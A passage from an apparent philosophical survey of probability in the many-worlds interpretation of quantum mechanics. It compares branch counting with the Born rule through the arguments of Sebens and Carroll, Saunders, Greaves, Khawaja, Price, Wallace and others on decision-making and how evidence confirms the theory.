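Indexed counting does prevent the drift. An agent who knows the whole procedure gives "up" 2/3 from the start and keeps to it until she looks. But the rule oddly makes her credence depend on when she plans to look. If the second measurement had 99 possible outcomes instead of two, her credence in "up" would be 99/100 if she waited for it and 1/2 if she looked first. She could bring her credence in a hoped-for result close to 1 by arranging for a device to keep measuring things on the branch with that result before she looked.

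### Does the environment matter?

Sebens and Carroll think that the real fault of branch counting is this dependence on events elsewhere. Their example, Once-or-Twice, has the same branching as Delayed Observation, but it gives the second measurement to someone else. Alice's device measures a particle with equal weights for "up" and "down". Bob's device measures a second particle only if Alice's result is "up". Bob watches, while Alice does not look until both measurements are over. The final state has three branches:

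(1/2) |up, then up⟩ + (1/2) |up, then down⟩ + √(1/2) |down, no second measurement⟩

The Born rule gives "down" a probability of 1/2 throughout, while naive counting gives it 1/2 before Bob's measurement and 1/3 afterwards. But Bob's measurement affects only Bob, his device and his particle, so Sebens and Carroll see no reason for Alice to change her mind about what her device shows.

They turn this thought into the Epistemic Separability Principle. Under this principle, an observer's credence that she is in a particular part of the universe should depend only on the states of the parts where she might be, given what she is experiencing. In Once-or-Twice, those parts are the two branches of the system made up of Alice and her device. Physicists can describe that system on its own, and the description is the same before and after Bob's measurement, so Alice's credence should stay the same.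 This rules out both naive and indexed counting, though local counting happens to give the right answer here.

The principle also yields the Born rule. Suppose one display shows a heart or a diamond, and another shows a club or a spade. There are two branches of equal amplitude, heart with club and diamond with spade. If the second display were wired the other way round, the branches would be heart with spade and diamond with club. The second display's wiring is part of the first display's environment, so an observer's credence in "heart" must be the same in both arrangements. By the same reasoning about the second display, her credence in "spade" must also be the same in both. In the second arrangement, "heart" and "spade" are on the same branch, so they have the same credence. They must therefore have the same credence in the first arrangement too, where they are on different branches,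 so each branch gets 1/2. For unequal amplitudes, Sebens and Carroll use mathematics much like Wallace's.

In his 2018 reply, Dizadji-Bahmani argues that branch counting is far more intuitive than the Epistemic Separability Principle in a branching universe. He also objects that the argument about Once-or-Twice treats equivalent mathematical expressions as descriptions of the same physical situation. He calls this step unjustified in Alice's case and inconsistent with how Sebens and Carroll set up their theory. They write the state after the first measurement in two mathematically equivalent ways, one suggesting a single Alice who has not yet branched and the other suggesting two Alices. They choose the second because it gives each Alice something to be uncertain about.

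The charge of inconsistency is not decisive, because Sebens and Carroll can say that both expressions describe one situation and that one shows its structure more clearly. The complaint about Alice's case is stronger. On their own picture, there are two Alices before Bob's measurement and three after it. The description of Alice and her device omits this change, which is what matters to a branch counter. Sebens and Carroll allow that events on Neptune would matter to Dr. Evil if they included making another duplicate of him. Their principle seems obvious when changing the surroundings does not change the number of copies, but in Once-or-Twice it changes that number. They can reply that a strengthened form of the principle gives equal credences to ordinary duplicates and Born-rule credences to branches, so that one rule covers both. That is an advantage, but it does not make a branch counter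 irrational for rejecting the principle.

### Counting branches of equal amplitude

Saunders accepts that credences should follow the number of branches, but argues that ordinary counting uses the wrong number. A real measurement produces huge numbers of branches for each outcome, and these branches differ in details of the device and its surroundings. How many show "down" depends on how the device responds to a "down" electron, not on the weight of "down". If an experimenter reduces that weight from 1/2 to one in a million, the ratio of "up" to "down" branches stays the same. It changes only when the weight reaches exactly zero and the "down" branches disappear.

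Ordinary counting is therefore discontinuous, since an arbitrarily small change in the quantum state can produce a large change in the ratio of branches. Saunders thinks this is fatal because no experimenter can align two devices perfectly. An electron prepared as "up" always has a tiny "down" component when another device measures it, so the ratio would never depend on how the experimenter had prepared the electron.

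His alternative is to divide the state into branches of equal amplitude and count those. If "up" has weight 2/3 and "down" has weight 1/3, dividing the state into 3,000 branches of weight 1/3,000 gives 2,000 for "up" and 1,000 for "down". A finer division gives the same ratio, apart from tiny rounding errors. The count follows squared amplitudes because branches that do not interfere are mathematically like perpendicular lines, whose squared lengths add as in Pythagoras' theorem.

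This removes Wallace's problem about the extra measurement. With equal weights and 1,000 branches, 500 show "up". The further measurement sorts those 500 into two groups of 250 but adds no branches, so the bet is worth *r*/2 before and after it. Saunders can therefore accept branching indifference as a principle about regrouping branches.

Saunders denies that the rule is ad hoc, because Ludwig Boltzmann used the same method in the 1870s to count the possible states of a gas. These states form a continuum, so Boltzmann divided them into cells of equal volume and compared the numbers of cells. The precedent shows that the method is natural, but not that the numbers are probabilities. Saunders acknowledges that treating them as probabilities remains controversial even in Boltzmann's theory.

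Saunders likens his rule to frequentism, which identifies probability with how often an outcome occurs, but he counts across branches at one time rather than along one branch over time. Franklin (2024), in *A Challenge for Humean Everettians*, thinks confusing the two helps explain where branch counting goes wrong. In a single world, frequencies along a branch match the probabilities across branches that should guide expectations, but the two can differ when there are many worlds.

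Khawaja objects to Saunders that decoherence already determines, if only vaguely, what the branches are, namely components that barely interfere with one another. One can set the limit on interference at different levels, but the number of branches does not follow the weights at any level. Saunders's equal-amplitude pieces must then be either an addition to Everett's theory or a replacement for the branches the theory was supposed to contain. Khawaja also denies that discontinuity is a defect. The Schrödinger equation works the same way whatever rule people use for their credences, and physics contains other discontinuous functions of the state, such as the function that equals 1 if a system has an exactly definite energy and 0 otherwise.

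Dizadji-Bahmani is right that a discontinuous rule is consistent with the physics. But it would make large differences in credence depend on whether a weight is exactly zero or merely too small to detect, which is a serious drawback in a guide to action. His other criticism is stronger. If decoherence leaves open how finely to divide the state, dividing it into branches of equal amplitude may be permissible, but Saunders needs this to be the only acceptable division. Saunders also concedes that his rule treats branches of equal amplitude as equally probable, and he relies on Deutsch's symmetry argument to justify this.

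## What each rule implies for choices and evidence

Suppose someone offers an agent a bet on a measurement in which "up" has weight 0.9 and "down" has weight 0.1. She wins $1 on "up" and loses $2 on "down". She values money in proportion to its amount, and the measurement produces one branch for each outcome. Under the Born rule, the bet is worth

(0.9 × $1) − (0.1 × $2) = $0.70,

so she should accept it. Under branch counting, it is worth

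(0.5 × $1) − (0.5 × $2) = −$0.50,

so she should refuse. A Born-rule agent and a branch counter can agree on every physical fact, including the weights, and still make opposite choices. They disagree about how much a successor's weight should matter.

### Caring by weight

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, interprets the weights as a "caring measure" of how much an agent should care about each successor, without appealing to uncertainty. She imagines deciding whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, her "up" successor has to eat olives, which she hates, and her "down" successor gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, nobody eats anything. Ordinary concern for her future gives her a reason to care about both successors, but it doesn't settle how to trade one's interests against the other's. The caring measure settles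 this by weighting each successor's interests, so if the chocolate is as much better than nothing as the olives are worse, she should sign when "down" has the greater weight.

Greaves does not think Deutsch's and Wallace's early proofs compel anyone to care in this way. She accepts the Born rule as close to a basic principle, and compares it to self-interest. Most people care about their own future selves, but they could not prove to someone without this concern that he was being inconsistent. She also argues for the rule by elimination. Branch counting fails, she says, because the number of branches is undefined, and no other systematic rule seems to be available.

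In *Probability in the Everett World*, Price answers the argument from elimination with an agent he calls Heretic, who applies the Born rule to a quantum state other than the actual one. When "up" and "down" have equal weights, she might treat them as having weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and so prefer a bet on "down". Her rule is systematic and does not require a definite number of branches. However, she keeps this preference even if erasing the records would make the two bets end in the same physical state, so she violates state supervenience. She also has no reason to choose one substitute state over another. Heretic shows that the Born rule is not the only rule one can formulate, but her rule is much less tempting than branch counting.

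### Khawaja's accuracy argument

Branch counting has a positive argument in its favour, which Khawaja bases on accuracy. Suppose an agent wants her successors to have accurate credences when they observe a result. There are *n* branches at that time, and *m* of them show "up". If her credence in "up" is δ, the squared error is (1 − δ)² on each "up" branch and δ² on each of the others. The total over all the branches is

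S(δ) = m(1 − δ)² + (n − m)δ².

The derivative of the total error is 2nδ − 2m, which is zero when δ = m/n. The second derivative, 2n, is positive, so this is a minimum. An agent who wants the smallest total error must therefore set her credence by counting branches. In the opening bet, a credence of 0.5 gives a total error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while the Born-rule credence of 0.9 gives 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82.

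The calculation depends on giving every branch equal importance. If she instead multiplies each branch's error by its weight before adding, the minimum moves to 0.9. Khawaja recognises that giving branches equal importance is the controversial step, and defends it with an example about pain. A successor on a low-weight branch has the same kind of brain as one on a high-weight branch, and his injuries hurt just as much. Yet a Born-rule agent may have to accept unbearable pain for millions of low-weight successors in return for a benefit to a handful of high-weight ones.

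The physicist Lev Vaidman calls a branch's weight its "measure of existence", which might seem to explain why pain in a low-weight branch matters less. But Khawaja points out that Vaidman also says this measure makes no difference to a particle's mass, spin or other physical properties. Greaves prefers to say that there is more of a high-weight successor, not that the successor is more real.

A Born-rule agent does not have to claim that low-weight pain is milder. People already give less importance to an unlikely injury without thinking it would hurt less. Khawaja can reply that people discount the injury because it probably won't happen, whereas the low-weight successor certainly suffers. The caring measure does not remove this difference.

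His comparison of millions with a handful is more vulnerable, because it assumes that there is a definite number of successors. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, sees no reason to expect even the ratios between the numbers of branches with each outcome to stay stable as physicists describe the branches more finely. If Wallace is right, there is no definite total error to minimise, and Khawaja's argument supports equal concern for successors but doesn't show how to turn that concern into a credence.

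### The worst-off successor

In *Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) doubts that an agent should add up her successors' interests at all. He imagines losing his right leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to replace it, and he assumes that the surgeons will copy his left leg. He then learns that they will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up with no legs. This makes him much less willing to go ahead, and hearing that the copy will be on a branch of very low weight doesn't reassure him.

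He draws on the familiar objection that maximising total welfare allows small gains for many people to justify a terrible loss for one. An Everettian might therefore adopt the principle of first doing no harm, and refuse to let any successor fall below some baseline for the sake of modest benefits to others. If the baseline is what she has now, she will reject the opening bet, because one successor loses $2. She might still buy lottery tickets, since most of her successors would lose only a little and one would certainly win the jackpot.

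Wallace's axiom of solution continuity excludes a strict version of this principle. Under the strict version, an agent who accepts a bet that pays $1 on every branch must refuse it if one branch instead loses $2, however small that branch's weight. Wallace objects that nobody could act on such preferences, because doing so would require distinguishing between acts with unlimited precision. The strict version is also useless in practice because it would forbid almost every act, including refusing the bet, since almost every act leads to disaster on some branch of minute weight.

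This reply does not rule out a milder version of Price's example. An agent could give bad outcomes more importance than their weight, as long as the extra importance shrinks to nothing as the weight does. Continuity permits this, so Wallace has to appeal to diachronic consistency, which such an agent may violate by evaluating a two-stage bet differently halfway through. She has a motive for this change that an ordinary gambler lacks, because before branching she cares about fairness among all her successors, while each of them may later care only about his own branch. Price's example therefore challenges diachronic consistency too, though Wallace's defence of that axiom applies to plans for fairness as much as to any others.

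### What a branch counter learns from experiments

The two rules also disagree about evidence. Suppose the agent makes ten measurements like the one in the bet, with two branches each time. This produces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches, one for each sequence of results. Eight "up" results occur in 45 of the sequences, nine in 10 and ten in one, so only 56 branches, or 5.5%, have eight or more. But their combined weight is

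(45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1²) + (10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1) + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.93.

About two-thirds of the branches (672) have between four and six "up" results, but their combined weight is only 1.3%.

The results that physicists record are like those on the 56 branches. Imagine a branch counter who begins with equal credence in Everettian quantum mechanics and in a one-world theory that gives "up" a 90% chance each time. She then sees eight or more "up" results. She had given this a credence of 0.055 if the Everettian theory was true and 0.93 if the one-world theory was true. Her credence in the Everettian theory should therefore fall from 50% to

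0.055 / (0.055 + 0.93) ≈ 5.6%.

If she makes thirty measurements instead and gets "up" 27 times, the odds against the Everettian theory rise to about 62,000 to 1. Real devices would not produce exactly one branch per outcome, but the conflict would remain because the ratio of branches does not generally follow the weights.

An agent who uses the Born rule would fully expect the same results. Everettians cannot reject branch counting just because it makes the evidence count against their theory, since the dispute is about whether the evidence supports the theory. They need some other reason to use branch weights when they assess the evidence.

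### Greaves and Myrvold on testing the weights

Wallace's theorem applies to agents who already believe the theory, so it does not directly provide that reason. In *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, Greaves separates the practical problem of how to act if the theory is true from the epistemic problem of how evidence could support it. An agent facing the epistemic problem must divide her credence among several theories, some with branching and some without.

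In *Everett and evidence* (2008; final version 2010), Greaves and Myrvold give an account of confirmation that covers both branching theories and theories of chance, without assuming that any branching theory is correct. They conclude that statistical evidence can confirm Everettian quantum mechanics in the same way as it confirms a theory of chance. According to Saunders in *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016), their argument includes a representation theorem whose axioms are entirely independent of quantum mechanics.

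An agent can test theories about weights without observing the weights directly, just as she can test theories about chances without observing chances. For example, she might be evenly split between two branching theories, one that gives "up" a weight of 0.9 and another that gives it 0.5. One of her successors sees nine "up" results and one "down", in a particular order. That sequence has a weight of 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039 under the first theory and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 under the second. If the successor updates using weights in place of chances, his credence in the first theory rises from 50% to about 98%.

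In her earlier paper, Greaves defends this way of updating with an argument about bets. A branching agent's caring measure determines the odds at which she will bet on a result. If her successors respond to the result in some other way, a bookmaker can offer a series of bets that loses her money on every branch. But Greaves admits that the argument does not work against someone who considers the result irrelevant to the theory and keeps her credence unchanged.

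The approach assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy general axioms of rational choice even while she is unsure which theory is true. It also assumes that she lets each theory's weights guide her on the supposition that the theory is true. Dawid and Thébault (2014) describe Greaves and Myrvold as giving branches primitive weights that follow the Born rule but are not probabilities.

Showing that branching indifference is unjustified would therefore not refute Greaves and Myrvold's account, which does not rely on Wallace's derivation. The account faces a more serious threat if a rational person may count branches instead of using weights. Two people could then agree on what each theory says, start with the same credences, see the same results and draw opposite conclusions. The evidence would confirm Everettian quantum mechanics only for people who had already chosen to use weights.

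David Papineau offers Everettians a possible defence. He argues that it is unfair to demand a proof that branch weights should guide choices, because philosophers have no agreed proof that objective chances should do so in a single world either. Price replies that probability in a single world is by its nature a guide to decisions under uncertainty, and that Everettians must first show that branching involves something similar. Papineau's point removes the demand for a special proof. But the equal reality of branches gives people a reason to count them, whereas few people are tempted to give every possible outcome in a single world equal credence.

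This extension of the objection should not be credited to Dizadji-Bahmani. The abstract and section headings of the 2015 paper concern Wallace's theorem and branch counting, and do not mention a reply to Greaves and Myrvold. The abstract of the 2018 defence of branch counting names only Wallace, and Sebens and Carroll, as opponents on that question.

### Misled observers and extra observers

In *One world versus many* (2009), Adrian Kent tests Greaves and Myrvold's method on imaginary many-worlds universes and argues that it runs into problems. He also argues that Everettians can't say an observer will "probably" see results that confirm the theory, because they have no ordinary notion of probability to use. In a universe that divides in two at each measurement and has no weights, people following Greaves and Myrvold's method would still infer weights. After ten divisions, inhabitants of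 some branches have seen nine "up" results and infer that "up" has a high weight, while others have seen nine "down" results and infer the reverse.

Emily Adlam made a more general objection in 2014. If Everettian quantum mechanics is true, the reasoning that leads physicists to accept it also leads observers on other branches to false beliefs, so physicists cannot trust that reasoning. Chance theories also allow for observers misled by unlucky results, but defenders of those theories can say such results are improbable. Everettians can say only that the misled observers have low weight, which raises the same worry about circularity as Everett's argument from frequencies.

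Another difficulty is that a branching theory contains more observers than a one-world theory. Price uses an Everettian version of the Sleeping Beauty problem to argue against Greaves's account of evidence. In the original problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking. Some philosophers think that when she wakes, her credence in heads should still be 1/2. Others say 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings happens after the coin lands heads.

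The reasoning behind 1/3 has a strange result when applied to theories instead of coins. Suppose someone starts with equal credence in a one-world theory and a branching theory, then closes her eyes during the ten measurements. Afterward, there is one observer in her position if the one-world theory is true and 1,024 if the branching theory is true. If she gives each possible observer equal credence, she becomes 99.9% sure of branching before she sees any results. She would still be about 98% sure after learning that she had eight or more "up" results, and a run of "down" results would make her even surer. Greaves considers and rejects an updating policy with a similar effect.

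A branch counter takes the observed statistics as evidence against Everettian quantum mechanics only if she does not also favour theories for containing more observers. So she must count observers when dividing her credence within a theory, but not when comparing theories. Many philosophers who answer 1/2 in the Sleeping Beauty problem reason this way, but the position still needs its own defence.

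Wilson examines a related puzzle in *The Quantum Doomsday Argument*. If branching doubles the number of people at each step, more than half of all the people who ever exist will exist at the last step. Someone who thinks she is equally likely to be any of them should therefore expect the end to be near, merely because she believes in branching. Wilson considers whether it helps if branches never share a past, but suggests that the best solution is a broader theory of what possibility is. Using branch weights instead of the number of people would also remove the growth, because the total weight is 1 at every step.

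### Attempts to ground the Born rule

Adlam and Barandes argue that the structure of Everett's theory rules out every way of obtaining the Born rule. They object to adding the rule as an axiom because branches are not fundamental. A chemist cannot derive the existence of tables from chemical laws and then add a law that tables are yellow, because the colour should follow from the chemistry too. In the same way, they think, an Everettian cannot derive branches from the quantum state and then stipulate their probabilities. But Saunders identifies chance with weight instead of adding it as a further property, much as physicists identify a gas's temperature with the average energy of its molecules. Wallace takes a similar view. This identification avoids the objection about tables, but it is convincing only if weight guides choices and supports theories as chance does.

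Adlam and Barandes argue against deducing the Born rule by citing the philosopher John Norton's claim that no argument can have a probability in its conclusion without one in its premises. This claim is not enough to rule out decision-theoretic derivations, since Savage's theorem derives a probability function from preferences. They also argue that any additional principles of rationality would either conflict with the physics of many worlds or be impossible to justify. Assessing this second argument requires examining the principles individually, as Dizadji-Bahmani does with branching indifference.

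Inferring the Born rule from experience requires past patterns to be a guide to future ones. Adlam and Barandes point out that almost every pattern occurs on some branch. An Everettian would have to add that "we" are on a branch where the familiar pattern continues, which comes close to assuming the rule. This is a strong objection to relying on past frequencies alone. It is weaker against someone who already has a reason to treat branch weight as chance, because a one-world theory of chance also allows irregular sequences but makes them improbable.

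Wallace objects to rejecting Everettian quantum mechanics on philosophical grounds. He argues that no known alternative reproduces more than a fraction of quantum theory's successful predictions, and that philosophers should reconsider their assumptions before abandoning such a successful theory. But many of those predictions are statistical, so their success supports the Everettian reading only if weights can connect the theory to the observed frequencies. Their success therefore cannot by itself answer critics who deny that connection.

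Nine months before Adlam and Barandes's paper, Ridley proposed changing the description of the quantum state instead, in *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (October 2025). He argues that earlier derivations rely too heavily on probability theory. His "Fixed Point Formulation" treats the two directions of time symmetrically and describes worlds as extended through time. He looks for the mathematical form of the Born rule as a recurring pattern in this extended state, then distributes an observer's self-locating credence over the region the pattern occupies.

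A time-symmetric theory is a natural place to look for such a pattern, because a weight is an amplitude multiplied by its complex conjugate, and physicists often associate the conjugate with evolution backwards in time. If worlds extend through time, probabilities might also belong to something more fundamental than gradually emerging branches. But finding squared amplitudes in the state does not show that credences should match them. Someone who thinks equally real worlds deserve equal credence can accept Ridley's physics and still ask why the size of a region should matter.
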